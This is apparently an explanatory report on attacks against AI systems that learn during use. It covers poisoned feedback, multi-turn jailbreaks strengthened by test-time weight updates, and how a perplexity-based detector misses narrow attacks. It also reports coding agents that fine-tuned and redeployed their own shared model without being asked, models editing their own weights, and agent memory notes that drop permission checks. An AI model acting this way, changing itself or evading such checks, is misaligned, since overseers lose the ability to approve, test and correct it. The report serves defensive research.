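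Trim-K also requires a good guess at K. Its guarantee covers only log-linear models, although the researchers ran preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones. Trim-K assumes that the attacker reverses labels on existing pairs, but an attacker with a chatbot account creates new examples and can choose which ones.

### Limits for each account

The per-contributor limit that Bursztein recommends for spam filters could also apply to ratings. In the Cursor example with 1,000 honest responses, an attacker needed more than 200 acceptances. If the operator counted at most five per account in any one context, the attacker would need 41 accounts instead of one. This would hinder the attacker, but not much where accounts are free. An attack that needs only 11 acceptances would require three accounts under the same limit.

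Limits on how much of each user's feedback counts can be very strict where honest users give little. At Meta's average of one heart per 1,000 messages, counting only a few hearts per person each month would still include all the feedback from most people. It would reduce the influence of those who use hearts a lot, such as people who treat the chatbot as a companion, which might be an improvement.

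An attacker can respond by spreading the feedback over many accounts, so the operator also has to look for accounts that act together. Zhang and colleagues, who described the travel assistant that learns to prefer a scam provider, recommend tracking how fast each source submits ratings and raising an alarm if, for example, five-star ratings for one result from a single region suddenly increase by 400%. Ratings that arrive in bursts or at fixed intervals suggest a script. These signs are most useful for subjects that get many ratings. For a subject that gets few, a rise from two ratings a week to ten is also a 400% increase, but it could easily be due to chance.

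No one seems to have published measurements of how well such limits protect a language model. It would not be hard to repeat the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment with the poisoned ratings split among a realistic number of accounts and a cap on each.

### Delayed release and rollback

Delaying training on feedback by a day, as Kloft and Laskov proposed for anomaly detectors, would give an operator time to find suspicious accounts. This suits a chatbot that gets a new version every few months, but it would remove much of the benefit of Cursor's method. At 1.5 to 2 hours per step, Tab goes through 12 to 16 versions in 24 hours, so the delayed feedback would all concern versions no longer in use. Cursor's researchers say that training Composer on such data would be harder and would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it is useful.

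An operator can instead offer the new version to a small group before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI did this before its flattering update, and the group's approval was one reason for the launch. The company has since said that it may add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers give direct feedback, and that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even if the measurements look good. Volunteers can describe problems that a count of thumbs-up ratings leaves out, but a small group is unlikely to ask about the one subject an attacker has chosen.

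If an attack gets through, frequent updates make it harder to undo. At five hours per cycle, Composer could go through more than 30 versions in a week. An operator who discovers the attack a week later has to find the last clean version and loses every improvement made after it. If the loop trains only on fresh responses, the poisoned ones will not come up again unless the attacker returns. But an operator who stores feedback and reuses it for the next model has to delete the poisoned ratings as well as restore the old weights.

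### Tests that users cannot influence

Cursor tests each version of Composer before releasing it. A good test should not depend on the feedback used in training, but some tests do. Han and colleagues found that their heart prediction model could forecast how many hearts a new chat model would receive, with a correlation of 0.95 over ten versions. They therefore suggest using it to decide which versions to release, alongside separate checks for safety and factual accuracy. Hearts from attackers in the heart prediction model's training data would distort this test and the reward in the same direction, so a poisoned chat model would get a better score, as Kaspersky's poisoned spam filter did.

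Tests with fixed questions may not cover the subject an attacker targets. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a model that had learned to choose a false statement 97% of the time scored 62.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 63.2% before the attack, so an operator who tested only general ability would have released it.

A more specific test would have easily found the insecure code. A program can detect generated code that switches off certificate checks, and running it before and after training would have clearly shown the rise from 3% to 53%. Operators can prepare such tests for well-known security flaws, and for flattery now that they know to look for it, but not for every false statement about every product.

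For those, an operator could have the old and new versions answer the same large sample of real questions and look for subjects where the answers changed unusually much. It could then check who supplied the feedback on those subjects. The operator wouldn't need a list of possible attacks, but it would need a sample large enough to include rare subjects, and someone to read the results. At Cursor's pace, that person would have five hours for each version of Composer and less than two for each version of Tab.

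## Chat models that update their weights during a conversation

Cursor takes up to two hours to turn user feedback into a new version of Tab, but test-time learning can update a model between messages. This leaves no time to test the new version before it answers. Test-time learning also works without ratings because the model trains on the text it receives, so anyone who can send a message can supply training data.

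### Why developers want test-time learning

The method comes from computer vision. A network trained on clear photographs does worse in fog, and developers cannot collect labelled pictures of every kind of weather in advance. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) tested a standard network that classified 93% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but only 65% of pictures with heavy artificial fog. After adapting to ten batches of foggy pictures, the network classified more than 80% of them correctly.

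The new pictures have no labels, so one method rotates each picture and trains the network to predict the angle. Another, TENT, adjusts a small share of the weights to make the network's predictions more confident.

A language model can train on the text in front of it by learning to predict it. In *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose this for specialist fields such as medicine and agriculture, where a general model may not know the vocabulary. Their method, TLM, trains a LoRA adapter to lower the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on each question. They report that TLM improved performance on specialist subjects by at least 20%.

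Another reason to update weights during use is to process long documents faster. A standard language model looks back at all the earlier tokens (words or parts of words) for each new one, so it slows down as the text gets longer. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that looks back only about 8,000 tokens and trains some of its weights on the text as it reads. On 128,000 tokens of text, the 3-billion-parameter model ran 2.7 times as fast as a standard model of the same size and predicted the text at least as well.

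Training on a question can help with the answer for the same reason that training on one batch of photographs helps with others. If a is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the question more probable, and b the direction for a certain answer, a small training step on the question changes the logarithm of the answer's probability by about

η (a · b)

If η = 0.1, a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 1), the answer's log-probability rises by 0.3, which makes the answer 1.35 times as probable. Hu and colleagues measured the dot product of a and b on matching questions and answers and found that it was zero or positive in 98.75% of batches.

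The formula applies to harmful answers too. If the model keeps its updates, their effects add up. Eleven steps like the one in the example would make the answer about 27 times as probable, enough to raise its probability from 1% to 27%.

### Early attacks on image classifiers

Many vision methods adapt to a whole batch of pictures at once, so one person's pictures can change the result for another's. These methods often subtract the batch average from a value that the network computes for each picture. Suppose a batch holds 19 ordinary pictures with an average value of 4, and one of them has a value of 5. If an attacker adds a twentieth picture with a value of 44, the average rises to 6, and the same ordinary picture goes from 1 above the average to 1 below it.

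Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) describe *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* as the first study of these risks. When 5% of the pictures in a batch were malicious, the network gave someone else's picture the attacker's chosen label more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added fog, blur and similar effects. The attacker had a big advantage because they knew the network's weights and could see the other pictures in the batch.

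Cong and colleagues tested an attacker with neither advantage, who developed the attack on a substitute network. Ten poisoned images cut one model's accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%, and none of four defences worked, though the model later recovered. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) compared existing attacks under more realistic assumptions and concluded that models that adapt at test time were more robust than researchers had believed.

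*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that is harder to notice than earlier targeted attacks. Those tended to push many similar pictures towards the same label, and an operator could spot the sudden excess of that label even without knowing the right answers. The newer attack makes a network misclassify only pictures that carry a trigger, such as a patch on a photographed object. It worked about 90% of the time, while the overall mix of predictions stayed close to normal. The attacker knew the network's original weights but not how it adapted, and could not see other people's pictures. The attacker's pictures also had to be in the same batch as the victim's.

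### A chat model that learns from each message

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the model learns from only one person at a time. The service works as follows:

1. The user sends a message, and the model answers it using the current adapter and the conversation so far.
2. The service trains the adapter on the user's message, but not on the model's answer.
3. It keeps the updated adapter for the next message.
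4. When the session ends, it deletes the adapter.

If φₜ is the adapter after message qₜ, and U is the update rule, then

φₜ = U(φₜ₋₁, qₜ)

A user who chooses every message therefore determines the whole series of adapters. The service uses TLM's update rule, which gives more weight to text the model predicts poorly, so unusual messages can have more influence than ordinary ones.

The attacker wants to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. They begin with a harmless request and move towards the harmful one in small steps, without changing the subject. This works on many models with fixed weights, because the earlier conversation influences the next answer. Feng and colleagues wanted to know how much updating the weights during the conversation adds to this effect.

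### The same messages with updates on and off

The researchers took 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and a separate language model wrote a conversation of 12 user messages for each goal. They sent each conversation twice, once with weight updates on and once with updates off. The first 11 messages were the ones the service could learn from, and the twelfth was the harmful request. Another language model rated the final answer from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 7 counted as a success.

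The table gives the percentage of goals the attacker achieved. "Best of ten" counts a goal as achieved if at least one of ten randomly varied answers to the last message succeeded.

| Model | Single answer, updates off | Single answer, updates on | Best of ten, updates off | Best of ten, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
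| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, updates raised the success rate by 13.00 percentage points for a single answer and 22.25 points for the best of ten. With only 100 goals, the ten-point difference for Gemma could be partly due to chance, but the success rate rose for all four models on both measures.

Retrying also helped the attacker more when the model updated its weights. With fixed weights, Llama mostly refused the same goals every time, so ten attempts succeeded on only five more goals than one attempt did. With updates, the gain was 20 goals.

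The two Qwen models answered at least half of the harmful requests without any updates, so most of their weakness does not come from test-time learning. For the other two, Gemma and Llama, an existing jailbreak may serve the attacker better. Feng and colleagues also tested one based on analogies, which sends nothing harmful before the last message. With fixed weights, it succeeded in a single answer on 40% of the goals with Gemma and 35% with Llama, both higher than the new attack achieved with updates on.

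### Which text causes the damage

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so updates of any kind might do so. To test this, Feng and colleagues let the model read and answer the attacker's messages as before but trained the adapter on different text. The table shows averages over the four models, calculated from their results.

| Text used for the updates | Single answer | Best of ten |
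|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 43.8% |
| The attacker's own messages | 47.3% | 66.0% |
| Harmless messages on the same subject | 33.8% | 43.5% |
| Harmful messages on another subject | 34.5% | 48.3% |
| Harmless messages on another subject | 31.8% | 43.5% |

The attack therefore needs text that is both harmful and close to the final request. Llama is a partial exception, because harmless messages on the same subject raised its best-of-ten rate from 20% to 30%. These results fit the dot-product formula, under which training on unrelated text should barely raise the probability of a particular answer.

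Turning on weight updates did not make the analogy-based jailbreak consistently more successful, and for Gemma its best-of-ten success rate fell from 64% to 48%. Updates also did not consistently help another jailbreak, which approaches its goal through seemingly innocent questions. They changed its results by at most 2.5 points.

Feng and colleagues then tested the adapter without the conversation by giving Qwen3-8B only the final request. The best-of-ten rate was 5% with a fresh adapter and 35% with the adapter from the attack. The attack's adapter had much less effect on other harmful requests. On the final requests from the other 99 conversations, a single answer succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 1% with a fresh adapter.

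Some of the harm also came from the text of the conversation, because the updated model had given different answers earlier in it. When the researchers kept the conversation from a session with updates but used a fresh adapter for the last answer, the best-of-ten rate was 80%. The rate was 67% with a conversation from a session without updates, and 85% with both the conversation and the adapter from the attack. A service that reset the adapter after detecting an attack would therefore have to delete the conversation too.

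### Updates that last for one answer

Systems that train briefly before each answer and then restore the original weights can also be dangerous, not just those that keep the adapter for a whole session. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested such systems in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, using 50 harmful requests and models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They counted a request as a success if any of ten answers to it was harmful.

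Without training, the average success rate was 4%. Training a LoRA adapter on only the request raised it to 17%. This worked less well on larger models. The success rate on Qwen3-32B never exceeded 2%, although the researchers had not tuned the training settings for the largest models.

The rate was 95% when the attacker could supply five examples, each pairing a different harmful request with the first few words of a willing answer. It was 93% when the model trained on the start of a willing answer to the request itself. Llama 3 70B's rate rose from 4% to more than 90% in both cases. These attackers can supply part of an answer, whereas Feng and colleagues' attackers can only write messages. The 95% and 93% rates are therefore better evidence about the risk of letting users supply training examples than about the risk of a chat service that learns from what people type.

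The researchers also found that their automatic judge could overstate the success of such attacks. A model that has trained on one short phrase may repeat it and then produce nonsense. The judge rated all 50 answers in one set of this kind as harmful, although none contained anything useful to an attacker. The researchers therefore counted an answer only if a second check found that it made sense.

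### Rewarding the most common answer

Test-time reinforcement learning aims to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes many answers to each question, 64 in the study described here. Training provisionally treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the answers that match it. On competition maths questions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 24.0% to 37.7% without any known solutions.

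In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) mixed jailbreak prompts into the maths questions used to train five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Training mostly strengthened whatever a model already tended to do. Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate of harmful answers fell from 36% to 2% on one collection of jailbreak prompts and rose from 82% to 94% on another.

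Refusals have an advantage in the vote because the program compares only the ends of non-numerical answers. If 20 of 64 answers end in the same apology and the other 44 each have a different ending, the apology wins. The researchers think this is why the models became safer more often than they became more dangerous.

But the injected prompts reduced the benefit of training on the maths questions for every model, including those that became safer. Llama-3.2-3B would have reached 31.5% without them, but reached only 18% to 22%, depending on the collection. An attacker could therefore spoil the training without getting any harmful answers.

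When Khattar and colleagues added 50 ordinary requests instead of jailbreaks, all five models still became more likely to give harmful answers, with Llama-3.2-3B rising from 4% to 20%. Rewarding a model for following instructions apparently also made it more willing to follow harmful ones. Harmless text did not consistently cause this damage in Feng and colleagues' test, but their service made at most eleven updates, compared with Khattar and colleagues' 350 training steps, and did not train on the model's answers.

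In the strongest attack, each prompt contained a jailbreak and a maths question, with an instruction to answer both. Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from about 1% to 45%, and its maths accuracy fell to 3.3%. But the result depended on the choice of jailbreaks. With another collection, the rate of harmful answers rose for the first 100 steps and then returned to its starting level.

All of these experiments used a lot of hostile data. In the main test, jailbreaks made up three eighths of the mixture, and in the last one every prompt contained a jailbreak. A model with many honest users would presumably change more slowly.

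### Screening before an update

An operator can check messages before the model learns from them or check the weights afterwards. Feng and colleagues tried both. To check messages, they used Qwen3Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and ended the session at the first message it flagged. This stopped all 100 attacks before the final request, on average at about the seventh message.

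This defence suits the attack well because safety filters are trained to recognise the same text that does the damage. An attacker who avoids harmful wording may get past the filter but, judging by the two other jailbreaks, gains little or nothing from the updates. However, Feng and colleagues did not test messages written specifically to fool Qwen3Guard.

They also give no false-alarm rate. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of innocent messages, it would end about one in ten innocent sessions within eleven messages. Under a milder policy, the model would answer a flagged message as usual but not learn from it. A false alarm would then only slightly reduce how much the model adapts to the user, so the operator could use a stricter filter for updates than for answers. The adapter would still contain whatever it had learned from earlier messages that passed the filter, so the operator might want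 to reset it as well.

Khattar and colleagues tested a much simpler filter, which gave a reward only if the most common answer was a number. It worked when jailbreaks and maths questions came in separate prompts but failed when one prompt contained both, because the model could give the harmful answer and then the number.

The check on the weights comes from Antonelli and colleagues. The operator keeps a private set of 100 harmful requests with the beginnings of willing answers, and measures the model's perplexity on these answers before and after an update. If the perplexity falls, the model has become more likely to give such answers. The detector calculates

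d = average fall in perplexity / standard deviation of the falls

and raises an alarm if d exceeds a threshold, which was 0.77 for Qwen3-8B. In the original tests, it caught every attack that used supplied examples and falsely flagged at most 2% of harmless requests.

Feng and colleagues tried the detector only on Qwen3-8B, where it caught none of their 100 attacks, 73 of which had succeeded. This failure follows from the formula. If an update lowers the perplexity of all 100 answers by about 5, with a standard deviation of 5, then d = 1 and the detector raises an alarm. But if the update lowers one answer's perplexity by 50 and leaves the other 99 unchanged, the average fall is 0.5, the standard deviation is still 5, and d is only 0.1. An adapter trained on a single harmful goal is much more like the second case.

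Setting a new threshold from the attack data did not help. The researchers also measured each update separately instead of comparing the first adapter with the last. At the original threshold, this version flagged 80% of the attacks and 81% of 400 ordinary conversations, so it could not tell the two apart.

This attack is only half covert in the sense used earlier. A test designed to detect its effect misses it, but the attack's messages do not look like ordinary use.

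### What would make this an attack on other people

In Feng and colleagues' study, the attacker changes the model only for their own session. Other users have their own adapters, and the service deletes the attacker's adapter when the session ends. Someone could still misuse the harmful answer, as with any jailbreak. The poisoned ratings studied by Hilel and colleagues can affect other users because the operator uses them to train a model that everyone shares.

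Other designs would let an attacker reach further.

| Design | How an attacker could affect someone else | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Many users share one adapting model | The attacker's input changes the answers others receive | Several on image classifiers. For language models, Khattar and colleagues showed harm to ordinary questions in a mixed stream but did not simulate separate users |
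| The service saves each user's adapter between sessions | Someone who briefly uses the victim's account leaves a lasting change | None in the studies described here |
| The model learns from documents it reads | The author of a web page or file supplies the training text | None in the studies described here |

The last design may be the most worrying, because the attacker would not need to use the service. Tandon and colleagues' model trains on whatever text it reads, so a contract or web page would become training data as soon as a user opened it. Even in Feng and colleagues' service, a user who pasted a stranger's document into a message would train the adapter on it. Deleting the document from the conversation afterwards would not remove its effect on the weights.

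It is hard to predict how well such attacks would work. The adapter in Feng and colleagues' test barely affected responses to other harmful requests, which suggests that one user's jailbreak would not make a shared model dangerous in general. But a dishonest seller might want such a narrow effect, and a filter for harmful text would probably let a false product description through. Nobody appears to have tested this on a chat model that learns during a conversation.

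The supplier of the original model could also exploit the updates. *Watch Your Steps* describes models that misbehave only after the user fine-tunes them, and a service with test-time learning would do a kind of fine-tuning automatically. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) reports that a single update on harmless data undid the safety behaviour of a specially prepared Llama model, and that testing a model's answers before the update cannot rule this out. The study used ordinary fine-tuning data rather than chat messages.

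The practical risk depends largely on whether companies offer such services. In May 2026, Antonelli and colleagues wrote that no provider had a dedicated interface for test-time training. To test their attacks on a commercial system, they used Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune LoRA adapters. They attacked GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model than the others in the study. After training on examples supplied by the attacker, at least one in ten of its answers to every request was harmful, and the attack cost less than $2. Training on the request alone had no effect. Feng and colleagues built their own service from open models and do not name a public one that works the same way.

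## Agents that change their own model or memory during ordinary work

The chat models in the previous section update their weights because someone built the service that way. A coding agent with access to a model's files may also change the model as one step in an ordinary job. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the AI security company Irregular, describes experiments in which agents did this without being asked.

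### A bug fix that replaced the model

Irregular loaded two copies of an open-weight model from the same checkpoint. One powered an application that translates plain-language requests into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented. The other powered the coding agent that maintained the application. The application scored 0% on a held-out set of kelp queries.

The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, local tests, training software and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model. It concluded that the model was at fault, fine-tuned it and swapped in the new version. From then on, the application and every new instance of the coding agent ran on the weights that the agent had fine-tuned.

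It is hard to call this disobedience, because the instruction specified a result but not a method, and fine-tuning is a standard way to teach a model a new language. But an engineer might instead have added a description of kelp to the application's prompt, which would have left the coding agent's own model unchanged.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix. The agent's ability also mattered a good deal. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when neither the task nor the code repository hinted at it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The experiments are therefore better evidence that agents will try fine-tuning than that they will usually succeed. Agents will probably complete these updates more reliably as they get better at long tasks.

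Many companies are not exposed to this today because their agents lack the file permissions needed to replace a model, but some developers want agents to have them. *SIA-W* describes an agent framework that first improves its own tools and prompts, then updates its model's weights by reinforcement learning on the task. On LawBench, a legal test, the framework scored 16 percentage points higher with both steps than with improved tools and prompts alone.

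### A memorised secret and a lost refusal

Irregular demonstrated two side effects of such updates. In one, the updated model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In the other, the update removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes reached every service and coding agent that used the shared model.

The first effect bypasses ordinary access controls. Suppose an agent collects training examples from an application's logs, and one log entry contains a customer's address. Even if the company lets only two employees read the logs, anyone who can send the new model a question might be able to get the address out of it, even after the company deletes the log entry.

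The second effect resembles the loss of safety training in models that users fine-tune on harmless data. Those users know they have trained the model, but a company that asked an agent to fix a bug might not know that the agent had also changed its own model, which would then need testing.

### Where an attacker could come in

Irregular's experiment involved no attacker, so how someone could exploit such an agent must be inferred from the set-up and from the attacks described in earlier sections.

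An attacker's easiest way to influence the training data would probably be to file a bug report. A typical report gives the request, the wrong output and the output the user expected, which is almost a finished training example. Suppose an agent finds 40 reports about kelp and writes 50 variations on each, for a training set of 2,000. An attacker who filed four of the reports would have shaped 200 of the examples. In *LLM Hypnosis*, that many finished examples firmly planted false claims, though in a different model and with a different training method.

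The agent could check the reports against the language's documentation, and would presumably reject an expected output that did not run. But an attacker could ask for output that does run, such as salary queries that omit the filter hiding other departments' records. If the agent then tested its new model on held-out kelp queries about other subjects, the score would rise as expected.

Someone who can add files to the repository could poison the training data directly, as with the open datasets discussed earlier. An attacker might also use prompt injection to influence the decision to train, and the effect of the injection would then end up in the weights. Fine-tuning was less likely when the problem had a clear fix in the application, so a planted report that earlier fixes of that kind had failed might make it more likely.

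The shared model adds a difficulty that the other cases lack. If θₙ stands for the weights after n updates and Dₙ for the next set of training data, then

θₙ₊₁ = Train(θₙ, Dₙ), where an agent running θₙ chooses Dₙ

At Gmail or Cursor, an attacker could influence the data but not the program that collected them. Here, a poisoned update also changes the agent that reads the next bug reports, picks the next examples and judges the result. If a user complained about the missing salary filter, the agent handling the complaint would run on the poisoned weights.

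### Editing weights without training

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that an operator cannot prevent these changes just by keeping training software away from an agent that can write to the weight files.

Researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice maths problems. The model could run Python code on the weights, read its internal states and compare edited and unedited versions of itself on the same problems. The researchers blocked gradients and optimizers, so the model had to work out each change itself.

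Its main fault was easy to see. Many answers never finished, because the model kept thinking until it reached the token limit. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. In an early session, the model compared its internal states for finished and unfinished answers, and found a direction u that separated them. It then weakened that direction in the two matrices through which one layer writes its output:

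W → W − 0.05 · u uᵀ W

For example, if u is (1, 0) and the layer would have written (4, 3), it now writes (3.8, 3). This change raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The best edit was even simpler: the model added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every layer of a certain type. This setting helps control how quickly those layers forget earlier text. After the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens, and accuracy rose by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. This edit came from the last of eight sessions in which the researchers' software tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it or withdraw. The model withdrew in five sessions. Each session started from the original weights, so the model was not building on its earlier improvements.

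Smaller models in the same family failed.

| Parameters | What the model did to its own weights | Accuracy before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | No edit to test |
| 4 billion | Added random noise, then withdrew its edits | 44.1% to 0% in its own tests |
| 9 billion | Added random noise and submitted the result | 47.5% to 0% |
| 27 billion, best session | Raised one setting throughout the network | 57.2% to 63.8% |

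The comparison slightly favors the largest model. In a session with the same token limit as the smaller models, it withdrew its edit. It succeeded in sessions with a shorter limit, which left time for more tests, and the 6.6-point gain also depended on the extra check.

Larger models had already edited smaller ones. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) summarises work in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The fault in that model was also a tendency to get stuck in loops. Willison cites criticism from Matthew Honnibal, who called the paper misleading because it mixed reading raw weights with running code on them, and Sean Goedecke, who argued that GPT-6 Astra had followed the steps a human researcher would take.

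Both studies show that useful edits can be tiny and need no training run. Fan and colleagues' sessions used only forward passes, the same computation as answering questions. The sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on one graphics processor. An operator who watches for training jobs would see nothing unusual, so permission to write to the weight files matters more than access to training software.

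The study is much weaker evidence that models will change themselves without being asked, since the researchers supplied the weights and requested an edit. The model fixed a conspicuous fault that it could measure in every practice run, and it planted nothing harmful or hidden. Writing one false fact into a network by hand would presumably be much harder. Refusals might be an easier target. If a single direction separated refused requests from answered ones, the formula above could weaken that direction in the same way, but Fan and colleagues did not try this.

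The researchers did test whether the model could repair damage. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with strong noise, which cut the copy's accuracy to zero, and told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. The undamaged model found a weight 1,397 times as large as the median in its matrix and capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping the values in the damaged matrix alone would have raised it to 55.0%. The test provides little evidence about whether the model could remove a backdoor, because poisoned training data change many weights slightly and would not normally leave such an obvious outlier.

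A handwritten edit is easier to record and undo than fine-tuning. If someone keeps the code, it is a short, complete record of the change, and subtracting 0.5 from the same setting undoes it. The agent would have to save that code somewhere it could not later alter.

### Memory files that loosen after routine chats

Most personal agents cannot change their weights, but they write notes that affect what they do later. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary conversation could make these notes dangerous without any attacker, in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*. They used OpenClaw, an agent that keeps its memory, instructions and tool habits in text files.

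The danger is that the agent overgeneralises. A user in a hurry might tell it to send one email without asking first. If the agent records in memory that this user does not want to confirm messages, it may send later emails without asking too.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 write 70 routine conversations of 24 turns each, in English and Chinese. They also made four variants of each, adding one malicious message, such as a fake note from a tool or a web page. After each conversation they rated every changed file from 0 to 3 on three questions: whether the change weakened the need for permission (a), widened the use of tools (t) or let the agent act with fewer checks (u). The harm score adds up the files:

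H = Σ w · (a + t + u) / 3

The weight w is 3 for core files such as long-term memory, 2 for files on identity and style, and 1 for the rest. A single change to long-term memory rated 2, 2 and 1 would score 5.

| Model running the agent | Routine chat | With one malicious message: lowest and highest of four types |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.03 to 4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.03 to 5.96 |
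| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 5.73 to 7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 3.66 to 4.96 |

The malicious versions contain the same routine chat plus an injected message, which added little to the scores. For every model, at least one type of malicious version scored lower than the chat alone. Most of the risky changes were in the memory files. Conversations based on 50 real chats from public collections scored lower but still led to some risky changes.

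The score rates what the agent wrote, so it does not show that the agent later did something harmful. When seven people judged 40 of the changes, the score flagged 87% of those that the majority considered risky, but it also often flagged changes that people considered minor.

Xu and colleagues also built a defence, StateGuard, in which other language models read each change to the files after a conversation and reverse the ones that look dangerous. With three models voting, it lowered the average harm score to between 0.03 and 0.14, missed only 4% to 5% of risky changes, and cost less than half a cent per conversation. But it also reversed 49% to 61% of harmless changes, so a personal assistant using it could forget much of what its user told it. The low harm scores mean little without that figure, because a guard that reversed every change would score zero.

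The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of deleting them. This would keep many harmless notes, although a user who is tired of confirming emails may not read the requests carefully.

Even so, the changes StateGuard checks are easier to inspect than changes to a model's weights, because each one is a few added lines in a named file. A reader can understand "never ask before sending" without running the agent, and deleting the line removes that instruction, provided the agent has not copied it elsewhere. Fine-tuned weights contain no such line to read or delete, so if an agent like Irregular's trained on its own notes, a bad note could still affect its behavior after the note was deleted.

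### Separate approval for training and for deployment

Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent's task includes changing the model and on how someone evaluates and approves the new model. Training and deployment can each be legitimate engineering work, but an agent permitted to do both can combine them into a lasting change that nobody separately authorised.

The two side effects in the experiment show why one approval is not enough. A reviewer could find a customer's address in the training data with a simple search, but a tester who did not know about the address would have little reason to ask the finished model for it. The lost refusal would be harder to spot in the data, since a set of harmless examples may not look suspicious, but a tester could discover it by sending the new model a few requests that the old one refused.

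Reviewing the data would also have the better chance of stopping the bug-report attack. In the case with 2,000 training examples, a reviewer who read 20 at random would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the attacker's 200. If the attacker had filed one report instead of four, the chance would be about 40%. Reading all 40 original reports would take little longer and would include every one the attacker filed, though the reviewer would still have to notice the missing filter.

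To enforce the second approval, an operator could let the agent train a copy of the model but withhold the credentials for replacing the deployed one. The approver should not be another agent running on the same weights, since an earlier update may have changed its judgement too. StateGuard used separate models as auditors for a similar job. The operator could also give the application and the coding agent separate checkpoints, so that repairing one doesn't change the other, but would then have to store and run two models.

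Each new version needs its own approval. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, points out that guidance on managing model risk assumes that a model does not change itself after validation, which is false for systems that update their own weights. For an agent that occasionally proposes fine-tuning to fix a bug, two reviews are a small burden. A system such as *SIA-W*, which improves by repeatedly updating its weights, would lose much of its speed if a person had to approve every step. Its operator could let it update freely on test data in an isolated environment, then review only the version that will leave that environment and all the data used in the updates.

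## Testing, signing and regulating a model that no longer matches its release

A reviewer's approval of a new model covers one particular set of weights. Software suppliers usually tie an approval to the files with a cryptographic hash and a digital signature, so that anyone who receives the files can check that they are the approved ones. This works for a model that never changes, but if a model keeps learning, the check fails after the first update, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

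### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if a downloaded model's hash matches the one its developer published, it is safe to assume the downloaded file is identical to the developer's.

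Someone who replaces a model on a download site could also replace the hash printed next to it. To prevent this, the developer combines the hash with a secret key to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. In the format of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), one signature covers a list of all the model's files and their hashes, so an attacker can't swap only the configuration file. According to the documentation of *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the program first verifies the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a public log of signing events, which could help a company notice that someone else had used its key.

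Google (2025) recommends signing models because nobody can inspect a collection of weights for tampering. A signature proves only that someone with the key signed the files and that the files have not changed since. If a company signs an open model containing a dormant behaviour that only fine-tuning activates, the signature is still valid.

Any update that changes the weights changes the hash. A single "not spam" report gives the two-weight spam filter a completely different hash. Comparing the old and new hashes doesn't show how much the model has changed, because a tiny correction alters the hash as much as replacing the whole model would.

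A mismatch between a deployed model and its release doesn't show whether the model was attacked or learned normally. For example, a spam filter that learns from user reports ends up with the same weights and hash whether a spammer or an honest user files a given report.

### Signing every version and adapter

An operator can sign every new version instead of only the release, as NVIDIA describes doing for its models. The operator can also sign adapters, preferably stating which base model each belongs to, because an adapter may behave differently on another base.

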